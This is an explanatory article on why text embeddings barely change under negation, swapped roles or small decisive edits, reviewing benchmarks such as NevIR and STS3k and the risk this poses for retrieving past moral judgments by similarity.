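# Insensitivity of text embeddings to negation, role reversal and decisive details

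## Text embeddings, similarity scores and the lookup of past judgments

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes from a piece of text. Developers train embedding models so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. A program can then compare two texts by doing simple arithmetic on their vectors. Search engines, duplicate detectors and the retrieval systems that supply documents to a chatbot before it answers all use this comparison.

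A known weakness of comparing text embeddings is that adding "not" to a sentence, or swapping the names of attacker and victim, can reverse its meaning but barely change its vector. This matters a lot when a program uses similarity to help decide a moral question, for instance by finding the most similar past cases and following the judgments people made on them.

### From a sentence to one vector

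An embedding model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of neural network layers then transforms these vectors (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). The layers mix information between positions, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan". Researchers call the resulting vectors contextual token vectors.

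At this point the sentence still has as many vectors as it has tokens. Pooling reduces them to one. The standard method is mean pooling, a plain average:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $x_j$ is the contextual vector of the token at position $j$. Averaging discards information, since two quite different sets of token vectors can have nearly the same mean. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in practice and found modern encoders fairly robust to it. However, they drew their text pairs at random from Wikipedia and did not test pairs that differ by one word.

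Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, used mean pooling by default but also tried taking the largest value in each dimension and taking the output at a special token placed before the text. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used the vector of the last token instead, reasoning that an average may dilute a small factual change.

Most systems finish with normalisation, which divides the vector by its length. Every embedding then has length 1, so embeddings differ only in direction. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, gives an example of mean pooling followed by normalisation.

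The usual score for how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

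A text of two tokens might have the contextual vectors (1, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 1). Their mean is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, so the normalised embedding is about (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). If another text has the pooled vector (2, 2, 1), also of length 3, the dot product of the two pooled vectors is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For a text with the pooled vector (1, 2, −2), the dot product with the original is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. Real embeddings have many more dimensions (320 in Adeola's small model), but the arithmetic is the same.

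### How training sets the distances

Pooling the output of an ordinary language model does not give good embeddings. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged the output of BERT, an early transformer language model, the resulting similarities agreed with human ratings less well than averages of older word vectors that ignore context altogether. The improvement comes from contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

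$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Training uses batches of $N$ text pairs. In the formula, $h_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, and $h_i^+$ is the embedding of its positive, the text that should lie close to it. The function sim is the cosine similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over the positives of all $N$ pairs, so the positives of the other texts act as negatives for text $i$. The loss approaches zero when text $i$ lies much closer to its own positive than to any other positive in the batch.

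The temperature, $\tau$, is a small positive number that sets how much a given lead counts. A lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives the positive about 7 times the weight of a negative at $\tau = 0.05$, and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau = 0.01$, so at the lower temperature even a slight lead brings the loss close to zero.

What the model learns depends on which positives and negatives the developers choose. In the simplest version of SimCSE, the positive is the same sentence, run through the network again with a different random part of the network switched off. A stronger version uses collections in which people had written, for a given statement, one sentence that must be true if the statement is true and one that must be false. The true sentence is the positive, and the false one is a hard negative, an example that looks like a match but is not one. Each hard negative adds a term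 to the denominator. Including them raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 84.9 to 86.2, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

For search models, the positive is normally a document that answers a query. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), each query comes with one relevant document and 15 hard negatives, and a batch holds 32 queries, so the model compares every query with 512 candidates. *Neurograf v1* uses no deliberately chosen hard negatives, and the other texts in its batches mostly concern different subjects. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that a model learns to distinguish only what its training forces it to distinguish. If every negative is about a different subject, the model can lower the loss just by separating subjects.

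### Three ways to compare two texts

A single-vector encoder, or bi-encoder, embeds each text separately as one vector. It is fast because a system can compute the embeddings of a whole collection in advance. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and outputs a relevance score. Every word of one text can therefore influence how the network processes every word of the other. According to Shah and colleagues, this joint processing captures information that a single vector often loses, including negation. However, a cross-encoder is much slower because nothing can be computed in advance. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a BERT cross-encoder about 50 million runs, or 65 hours, compared with about 5 seconds using embeddings.

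Late interaction lies between the two. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) keeps one vector per token, finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up these similarity scores. A system can still store the document's token vectors in advance, though they take more space than a single vector. *LIR* (2025), the announcement of a workshop on late interaction, still describes one vector per text as the dominant approach. Many systems use a single-vector encoder for a fast first selection and then a slower model to reorder the results, a step known as reranking. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) accordingly presents three embedding models and three reranking models.

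### Searching a store of past judgments

The same method can search a store of precedents, which are past cases recorded with people's judgments on them. In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the program embeds the description of a new case, compares it with the embedding of every stored case and returns the *k* most similar ones, with *k* chosen by the designer. A person or a language model then decides the new case using those precedents. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, propose this for tasks such as moderating online comments and treat the distance between two embeddings as a reasonable proxy for how relevant one case is to another.

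Past judgments are attractive because written rules use imprecise language that people interpret differently in borderline situations, whereas a decided case shows how a community applied its values to particular facts. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes guiding the behaviour of AI systems with such cases, assembled with the help of experts, the public and language models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this approach to courts, where the holding of an earlier case supplies a rule and its facts supply an example of the rule in use. Looking up cases by embedding similarity assumes that the facts that decided a case noticeably affect its embedding.

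### Four pairs of cases and one test

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one small edit. In the four invented pairs below, the edit changes the moral verdict.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Tom read Ana's diary after she said he could. | Tom read Ana's diary after she said he could not. |
| Roles | Lee hit Sam after Sam threatened Lee's child. | Sam hit Lee after Sam threatened Lee's child. |
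| Consent | Maya agreed to be filmed, and Jon filmed her. | Maya refused to be filmed, and Jon filmed her. |
| Intent | Omar broke his neighbour's window by accident. | Omar broke his neighbour's window on purpose. |

Tom's reading is harmless with Ana's permission, but the added "not" makes it a breach of her privacy against her express wish. The two sentences about Lee and Sam contain the same eight words. If Lee hits Sam, a parent strikes someone who has threatened their child, which many people would excuse or judge mildly. If Sam hits Lee, the person who made the threat goes on to assault the parent. Jon does the same thing in both versions of his case, but Maya's refusal makes it a wrong against her. The neighbour's window is broken in both versions, but an accident calls for an apology and perhaps payment, while breaking the window deliberately is vandalism.

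The test for an embedding model needs a third text, a paraphrase, which says the same thing in other words. For the diary case it might be "Ana gave Tom permission to look through her journal, and he did." A good similarity score should put this paraphrase closer to the original than the version with "could not", even though the version with "could not" repeats the original almost word for word. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, writes the condition as

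$$\cos(T,P) - \cos(T,N) > 0$$

where $T$ is the original text, $P$ the paraphrase and $N$ the negated version. The same condition works for any other edit that changes the meaning.

Cao gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters scored its similarity to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. One common model, gte-base-en-v1.5, scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and a simple negation of the original headline at 0.94. Eight of the nine models compared scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally.

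The test result is the share of triplets in which the paraphrase scores higher than the wrong text. This share depends heavily on how far the paraphrases depart from the original wording. Adeola's rewrites average 574 words against 116 for the originals, so the test is severe, and before further training the model scored the rewrite higher in only 0.42% of 8,327 cases. The average margin in favour of the wrong text was 0.12 for the least expanded quarter of the rewrites and 0.22 for the most expanded quarter. Failure rates from different collections are therefore not directly comparable, and the test is much easier to pass when the paraphrases are short and keep most of the original words.

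### Why a high cosine proves little

A cosine above 0.9 between a sentence and its negation can't be called a failure on its own, because 0.9 has no fixed meaning. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used encoders on the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human ratings. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced the benchmark in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. Its ratings run from 0, for completely dissimilar sentences, to 5, for sentences that mean the same thing. A rating of 3 means the sentences are roughly equivalent, but some important information differs or is missing.

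Tacheny rescaled the human ratings to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated about a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the cosine reached 0.8 for 17.5% of them with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. Yet all six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86.

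GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion thread about one of the E5 embedding models, reported a cosine of 0.76 between "I just love fruit" and an unrelated sentence, and 0.79 between the single words "armadillo" and "read". A developer of the model replied that the scores cluster between 0.7 and 1.0 because of the low training temperature, 0.01, and that only their relative order matters. The model card, Hugging Face's *e5 large*, also describes the narrow range as expected.

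A cosine similarity of 0.95 between a case and its opposite is hard to interpret without knowing how the same model scores paraphrases and unrelated texts. Adeola therefore compares rankings and margins within each model rather than absolute values. The lookup of precedents also depends on ranking, because nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the highest-scoring cases, however small their lead.

To correct for the unequal scales, Tacheny fits an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to the scale of human ratings. This makes the scores easier to interpret and lets one threshold serve for several models. It cannot fix a failed minimal-pair test, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores, so a negated sentence that scores higher than a paraphrase before the conversion will not score lower afterwards.

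## Negation: how close a sentence stays to its denial

The polar bear headline comes from a larger experiment. Cao took the sentence pairs of the STS Benchmark, rescaled their human ratings to run from 0 to 1, and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The program adds a negation to the verb or deletes an existing one, so "The horse is white" becomes "The horse is not white". Each model then scored the first sentence against its original partner and against its denial. Cao tested eight recent general-purpose encoders, and two older ones for comparison.

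Cao sorted the pairs into five bands by human rating. In the lowest band (0 to 0.2), where the partners share a topic at most, the denial scored higher than the partner in 99.27% of cases on average. The next two bands gave similar results. In the fourth band (0.6 to 0.8), where the partners are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, the denial scored higher in 51.57% of cases. In the top band (0.8 to 1), where the partner is a paraphrase or close to one, the partner instead scored higher in 77.25% of cases.

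The 99% figure is the weakest evidence of a fault, although it sounds the worst. Most people would probably agree that "The horse is white" has more in common with its denial than with a sentence about share prices. The top band is the fair test, because there the partner has the same topic and the same meaning. Cao uses the fourth band to place the denials on the human scale. The models score a sentence and its denial about as similar as two sentences that people call roughly equivalent. But nobody rated the denials themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores, which lay between 0.6 and 1 in every band.

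The polar bear headline is in the top band and is unusually hard for that band. No model scored the paraphrase above the denial, though the denial led by only 0.03 with the two English E5 models. Across all the comparable cases, the general-purpose encoders scored the paraphrase higher roughly three quarters of the time, ranging from 72.55% for e5-base-v2 to 83.64% for mxbai-embed-large-v1. The two older encoders did so 71.45% and 73.82% of the time.

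These results are far better than Adeola's 0.42%, as expected, since the paraphrases are short and often keep much of the original wording.

A single "not" makes up less of a long sentence than of a short one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negated version produced a higher cosine of 0.98.

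### How much of the effect is shared wording

A denial usually repeats the original and adds a word, while a paraphrase replaces many of the words. A test that compares the two therefore varies both meaning and shared wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The index was about 0.72 between natural reversals and their originals, and about 0.06 for full restatements with the same meaning.

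Frias then built a small collection that separates the two influences. Each original sentence has variants that agree with it and variants that oppose it. In each group, some variants are worded much like the original and others very differently. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original constraint. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on both tasks, for a total of 18 combinations.

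The results use AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposing pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every opposing pair has a higher cosine than every agreeing pair. When Frias compared closely worded opposites with distantly worded agreements, as a natural test would, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and never above 0.04.

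When a complete reversal and a paraphrase both had an overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest configurations, a BGE model and mxbai, separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Both models come from families that Cao had also tested. Other encoders did much worse. Across the balanced collection, the configuration that Frias had found in a working product scored about chance, with 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

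Distances between embeddings show the same pattern. A reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 comparisons with unequal wording, but more in 29 of the 36 with equal wording. So the better encoders do respond to negation, but a large difference in wording easily outweighs its effect.

Frias's collection has only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, labeled by one annotator, so the results are uncertain. The best result, 0.90, has a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. The finding still changes how to read older results, such as those Blagec and colleagues reported in 2019. They found that negated and antonym pairs in biomedical text had average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, higher than those of truly similar pairs, on every model they tried. Frias points out that those pairs came from naturally assembled text, where reversals tend to share more words than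 paraphrases do.

When a program looks up past cases, nobody has controlled for how much wording each stored case shares with the new one. Suppose one stored case nearly copies the new case but reverses the permission, while another has the same deciding facts in different words. The near-copy then has a large advantage because of its wording. If people wrote all the stored cases independently, near-copies should be rare, and a strong encoder has a better chance of ranking the cases correctly.

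### Ranking two documents that differ in a negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests whether a search system can match a short query to the right one of two much longer texts. The benchmark is built from CondaQA, a reading-comprehension collection in which people edited natural paragraphs to undo a negation or change what it applies to. It contains 2,556 pairs of documents. Each document is about 113 words long, and the two in a pair usually differ in five to ten words.

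In one pair, both documents describe how stainless steel replaced nickel in coins. One makes an exception for the United States and Canada, and the other includes them. Crowd workers wrote a query for each document. In this case, one query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did. The workers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the documents, because a program could then pick the right document by matching words.

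A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Weller and colleagues chose this rule after noticing that models tended to rank the same document first both times. If each query were scored separately, such a model would score 50% while ignoring the negation.

The arithmetic of single-vector encoders explains why so many of them fall below 25%. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the normalised embeddings of the two queries, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for those of the matching documents. The model earns credit when

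$$q_1 \cdot (d_1 - d_2) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q_2 \cdot (d_1 - d_2) < 0$$

The two queries often differ by only a few words, so their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The two products then usually have the same sign, so the same document ranks first for both queries and the model gets no credit. A score of 8% therefore suggests that the model is insensitive to the negation. A model that systematically reversed negations would rank the documents in the wrong order for both queries, which Weller and colleagues found was uncommon.

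In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment, obtained almost the same scores for the old models and added newer ones. None of the models in the table had extra training on NevIR.

| Model type | Models in Weller and colleagues | Models added by van den Elsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based (sparse) | 2.0–8.7% | 9.9% |
| Single-vector encoder | 6.8–11.1% | 6.8–39.0% |
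| Late interaction | 13.0–19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder | 22.4–50.6% | 31.6–65.2% |
| Language model asked to order the documents | not tested | 11.4–77.3% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 25% |

In 2023 every single-vector encoder scored below 12%. Late-interaction models did somewhat better, but only some cross-encoders beat chance. Late interaction could in principle match a negation in the query with one in the document, but when Weller and colleagues inspected a sample of ColBERT's matches, no query token had a negation word as its best match.

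By 2025 the types overlapped in their scores. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 16.2% and text-embedding-3-large 22.6%, both below chance. Several encoders built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters scored only 13% to 20%, so a large model was not enough. GritLM-7B was the exception, at 39.0%. Its developers trained it to generate text as well as embed it, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may help, though they did not isolate the cause.

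The highest scores came from models that read the query and documents together, as rerankers do. A cross-encoder from the company Jina scored 65.2% with only 278 million parameters. Among general language models asked to rank both documents, GPT-4o scored 70.1% and o3-mini 77.3%. The smallest of these language models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 11.4%, so reading the texts together does not guarantee a good result. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores are best treated as historical.

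NevIR seems easy for people, since three annotators ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake, but some items are harder than this small check suggests. GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a pair with a query about whether an event was officially organised, where one document described formal exhibitions and the other informal ones.

Van den Elsen and colleagues also criticise NevIR for having no baseline for how well each model ranks similar documents without negation, so unfamiliar material could account for part of a low score. A model's NevIR score also seems to be a poor predictor of its performance on ordinary ranking measures. Both problems limit what can be concluded from the exact percentages, but neither explains why models so often rank the same document first for two opposite queries.

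### Recent encoders on a larger collection

Newer single-vector encoders still give a negated document almost the same score as the original. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, started from collections that list short factual claims for each search topic, along with the documents that support them. A language model wrote a contradiction of each claim, then edited a supporting document so that it supported the contradiction instead. In one case, the model changed "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated" in a sentence about a child's white blood cell count. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

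Abrishamchian and colleagues compared the scores of the two documents in each pair for the same search topic. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of pairs and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small in 52.2%. The median difference between the two scores was about 0.01 for both models. BM25, a much older formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs. When the edits altered less than 2% of the text, BM25 did so in 83.9% of pairs, and the two embedding models in 58.1% and 56.3%.

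These percentages do not measure accuracy the way NevIR scores do, because the query is a search topic and does not specify one side of the contradiction. BM25 uses word counts, with no representation of meaning, and slightly lowers a document's score as the document gets longer, so an added "not" alone could push an edited document below the original. The tiny score differences are more informative, because they show that reversing a claim inside a document hardly changes how well the document matches its topic.

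The edits are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, and the other in only 58%. Some of the small differences may therefore come from edited documents that still partly support the claim.

### Queries that exclude something

In NevIR the decisive difference lies in the documents. ExcluIR, a benchmark by Wenhao Zhang and colleagues, instead uses queries that ask for one thing and rule out another, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" It has 3,452 such queries, each with a document that answers it and a document about the excluded thing. In the basic test a model has to rank the first document above the second, so random ranking gets half of the queries right, compared with a quarter of the pairs on NevIR.

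Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, used the same queries to search all 90,406 documents in the collection. They counted how often the answer and the excluded document appeared among the top five results. Without any correction for the exclusion, four embedding models gave these results:

| Embedding model | Answer in top five | Excluded document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 93.8% | 87.9% |
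| text-embedding-3-large | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 93.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 94.2% | 73.6% |

All four models do very well at finding the answer, but they also usually return the document that the user asked not to see. The figures don't measure which of the two ranked higher, so they can't be compared directly with the basic test.

One query asks for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". Kim and colleagues also searched with the exclusion removed from such queries, leaving only the part about Friday Harbor in this case. The excluded documents then turned up substantially less often, although the search also missed more of the answers. Naming the unwanted airport thus makes the model more likely to return documents about it. The encoder treats the name as part of the query's subject, and the word "without" has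 little effect.

### Which kinds of negation fail most

"Not" is only one way to deny something. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) divides negation into several kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Typical markers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | no, not, none | Ana did not agree. |
| Exception | except, besides | Everyone except Ana agreed. |
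| Quantifier | all, some, no | "No guest agreed", against "All guests agreed" |
| Affix | un-, dis-, -less | Ana was unwilling. |
| Implicit | refuse, deny, fail | Ana refused. |
| Antonyms | fast and slow, north and south | "Ana answered slowly", against "Ana answered fast" |

Petcu and colleagues had a language model generate about 3,000 test items covering all these kinds, and scored them by NevIR's rule. Exceptions were the hardest, and the only kind that differed significantly from all the others. An exception removes some members from a set, whereas a simple negation such as "Ana did not agree" contradicts the whole statement "Ana agreed". If someone asks for Tom Hanks films other than *Forrest Gump*, a page about *Forrest Gump* still fits most of the request.

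Petcu and colleagues also sorted NevIR's 225 validation pairs by type of negation, and found 79 explicit, 54 formed with an affix and 44 implicit. Models scored higher on the explicit negations than on the other two types. A test that only inserts "not", as Cao's does, may therefore understate the problem. Stories about consent and promises often depend on these other forms, in words like "refused" and "unwilling".

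The differences between kinds of negation are only rough. In a later version of the paper, Petcu and colleagues report that human annotators picked the right passage for both queries in only about 66% of the generated items, which suggests that many items are unclear. Late interaction also did well on the generated items despite scoring poorly on NevIR, perhaps partly because the generated passages are only about 35 words long, so a negation makes up a larger share of the text. Single-vector encoders did badly on every kind, except Sentence-T5, which was trained on the same sort of true-and-false statement collections that improved SimCSE.

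The taxonomy leaves out scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. "She agreed to the photo but not the video" and "She agreed to the video but not the photo" contain the same words but describe different permissions. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested scope in CLAP and WAVE-7B, two models that embed text and audio recordings in a shared space. When the negation moved from one sound to another, the two texts still had a similarity of 0.70 in CLAP and 0.90 in WAVE-7B. Replacing a sound with a different one lowered the similarity in CLAP further, to 0.58. Both models' embeddings thus reflected which sounds the text mentioned better than which sound it denied. Encoders trained only on text may behave differently.

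Double negation is another omission, and Cao found better results on it. In the SemAntoNeg benchmark, a model must pick the one true paraphrase out of three candidates. The paraphrase combines a negation with an antonym, so "The door was not open" should match "The door was closed". Cao's two older encoders averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing, while the eight general-purpose encoders averaged 58.6%. One encoder built on a large language model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 81.8%. The same encoder scored 19.0% on NevIR, where the texts are much longer and credit requires two correct rankings, so success on short sentences does not guarantee success on paragraph-length texts.

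### The objection that both texts share a topic

A sentence and its denial are about the same thing, so one could argue that their embeddings should be similar. The human rating scale partly supports this argument, since pairs earn credit for a shared topic and shared details, and Cao notes that the scale's definitions hardly mention negation. "The minister resigned" and "The minister did not resign" belong together when the task is to sort news stories by subject. Cao also warns that training a model to separate sentences from their denials could make it worse at such tasks.

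The objection also applies to the first step of many searches. Someone checking whether a drug is safe in pregnancy needs the studies that found harm as well as those that found none. Weller and colleagues accept that an encoder that ignores negation may be good enough to gather candidates if that step doesn't need high precision. A later step can then read the candidates and separate them.

However, a shared topic only justifies giving the denial a high score, not a higher score than a paraphrase, which shares the topic and also has the right meaning. The objection therefore accounts for the 99% in Cao's lowest band but not the 23% in the top band. It also doesn't justify errors on NevIR, where both documents share the topic but only one matches the query.

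The objection fails altogether when a program acts on the match without rereading the text. Weller and colleagues reproduce a Google result for a question about what to do after a seizure. It listed actions, such as holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, that appeared on the source page as things not to do.

Frias examined a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions falls below 0.60. In one test, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" was changed to an instruction to administer it. The two versions share a topic but give opposite instructions, and their cosine was 0.9608. None of the 56 altered instructions tested triggered the alarm, and the lowest cosine was 0.832.

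Looking up precedents involves both uses. Earlier disputes about diaries are a sensible place to start with a new dispute about reading one, because they share its topic. Whether an earlier judgment applies depends on facts such as whether the owner gave permission. A program that copies the verdict of the nearest case gets the wrong answer if that case differs on permission. A careful reader could still learn from that case by comparing the two and seeing that permission decided the matter.

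## Swapped roles: who did what to whom

A role swap keeps the same words in a sentence and changes only their order, whereas a negation changes the words, usually by adding a "not". In "Lee hit Sam after Sam threatened Lee's child" and "Sam hit Lee after Sam threatened Lee's child", only the word order shows who hit whom.

The simplest kind of encoder gives each word a fixed vector and adds the vectors up. For both sentences it computes

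$$v_{\text{Lee}} + v_{\text{hit}} + v_{\text{Sam}} + v_{\text{after}} + v_{\text{Sam}} + v_{\text{threatened}} + v_{\text{Lee's}} + v_{\text{child}}$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the two embeddings are identical and their cosine similarity is exactly 1. A paraphrase such as "Lee struck Sam because Sam had threatened Lee's child" uses new words, so its cosine similarity with the original will normally be below 1. When it is, the encoder scores the role-swapped sentence above the paraphrase and fails the minimal-pair test, however good its word vectors are. In the diary case, the negation adds a vector for "not" to the sum, so a paraphrase that changes the sum less could still score higher.

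Modern encoders mix information between positions before pooling, so they can give "Lee" one vector as the attacker and another as the victim. The experiments measure how much of this difference reaches the final embedding.

### Early tests

In *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) built triplets from a sentence, its passive form and a version with the roles swapped. For "Lilly loves Imogen", the passive is "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and the swap is "Imogen loves Lilly". The passive should score as more similar to the original than the swap does, because it means the same thing.

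Three encoders that combine word vectors got every triplet wrong. The other two were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and so have access to word order. SkipThought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences, got 4.71% right. InferSent, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, got 2.24%. InferSent's average cosine similarity with the original sentence was 0.94 for the passive version and 0.98 for the role-swapped version.

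The same two networks did far better on negation, where InferSent got 91.10% right and SkipThought 78.19%. Some of the gap comes from wording, though, because the paraphrases in the negation test replaced a single verb with a synonym, such as "chatting" for "talking", while a passive rearranges the whole sentence and adds words.

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using comparisons. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" was followed either by the same sentence again or by "The man is more cheerful than the woman". A classifier used the embeddings of both sentences to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. It scored 50.0% with averaged word vectors, the highest score possible with them, and 50.37% with InferSent.

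InferSent's classifier mostly labeled the second sentence as following from the first. Dasgupta and colleagues traced this to the training data. Among the 1,000 training pairs that shared the most words, only 8.5% were contradictions, so shared wording was a reliable sign that two sentences agreed. After they added 40,000 comparison pairs to the data and retrained the network, its accuracy on new comparisons rose above 99%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. InferSent could therefore represent word order, but its original training had rarely required it.

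*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT's word predictions rather than its embeddings. Its role-reversal set has 88 sentence beginnings, taken from a study of human brain responses. One is "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", which "served" completes well. If "customer" and "waitress" are swapped, "served" becomes an unlikely ending. The smaller of two BERT models gave the ending a higher probability in the original context than in the swapped one for 75.0% of items, and the larger model did so for 86.4%.

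Many of the differences were tiny. When Ettinger required a gap of more than 0.01 in probability, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. By comparison, the share of people who chose a given ending differed by 0.233 on average between the two contexts. BERT clearly made some use of the roles, but it made no use of "not" in Ettinger's simplest negation items, where both models always rated "bird" as a more likely ending than "tree" for "A robin is not a". So the order of difficulty that Zhu and colleagues found did not hold for BERT.

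### Swaps and negations in later encoders

Later work on embedding models also found negation somewhat harder. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, used a parser to turn one sentence of a paraphrase pair into a graph of who does what to whom. They altered the graph and generated a new sentence from it. Swapping two nodes could turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". They then counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the true paraphrase, across 29 embedding models:

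| Alteration | Altered sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its antonym | 30.96% |
| Negation | 29.17% |
| Role swap | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | 10.33% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |

A role swap is in principle the harder test, because a model that only adds up words can't detect it, but it wasn't harder for these encoders. They still failed in one case out of five, which is a lot for a program that follows the nearest precedent.

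The exact rates depend on how Li and colleagues made the sentences. They swapped random parts of the graph, so the agent and patient did not always change places, and some results were implausible, such as leaves eating a horse. They also kept only the alterations that a separate model classed as contradictions with more than 90% confidence, which may have removed subtler cases. On the whole test, sentence-t5-large did best, and Sentence-T5 was also the exception among single-vector encoders in the tests of different kinds of negation.

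*The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) tested five older encoders on PAWS, a collection of Wikipedia sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Sentence-BERT's average cosine was 0.97 for pairs with the same meaning and 0.96 for the others. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, the averages were 0.87 and 0.56. Most of that gap disappeared on PAWS, where shared wording does not distinguish the two groups. These averages do not show how often the model would rank an individual pair wrongly.

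### How people rate swapped sentences

A swapped sentence has the same participants and action as the original, so the two should be somewhat similar. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) measured how similar people think such sentences are. Their collection, STS3k, has 2,800 sentence pairs that vary one or more elements in a controlled way. After attention checks, they kept ratings from 501 people, about 20 for each pair on a seven-point scale. The raters agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.953 when the researchers split them into two halves and compared the average ratings.

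Of these pairs, 1,735 are adversarial, meaning that similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning. Some swap two elements, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help", and others swap three or four. Others add details without changing the event, so that "The plane crashed in the desert" becomes "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night".

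The table gives rank correlations between model scores and human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the model tends to reverse the human order.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
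| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Separate comparison of each role | 0.652 | 0.647 |

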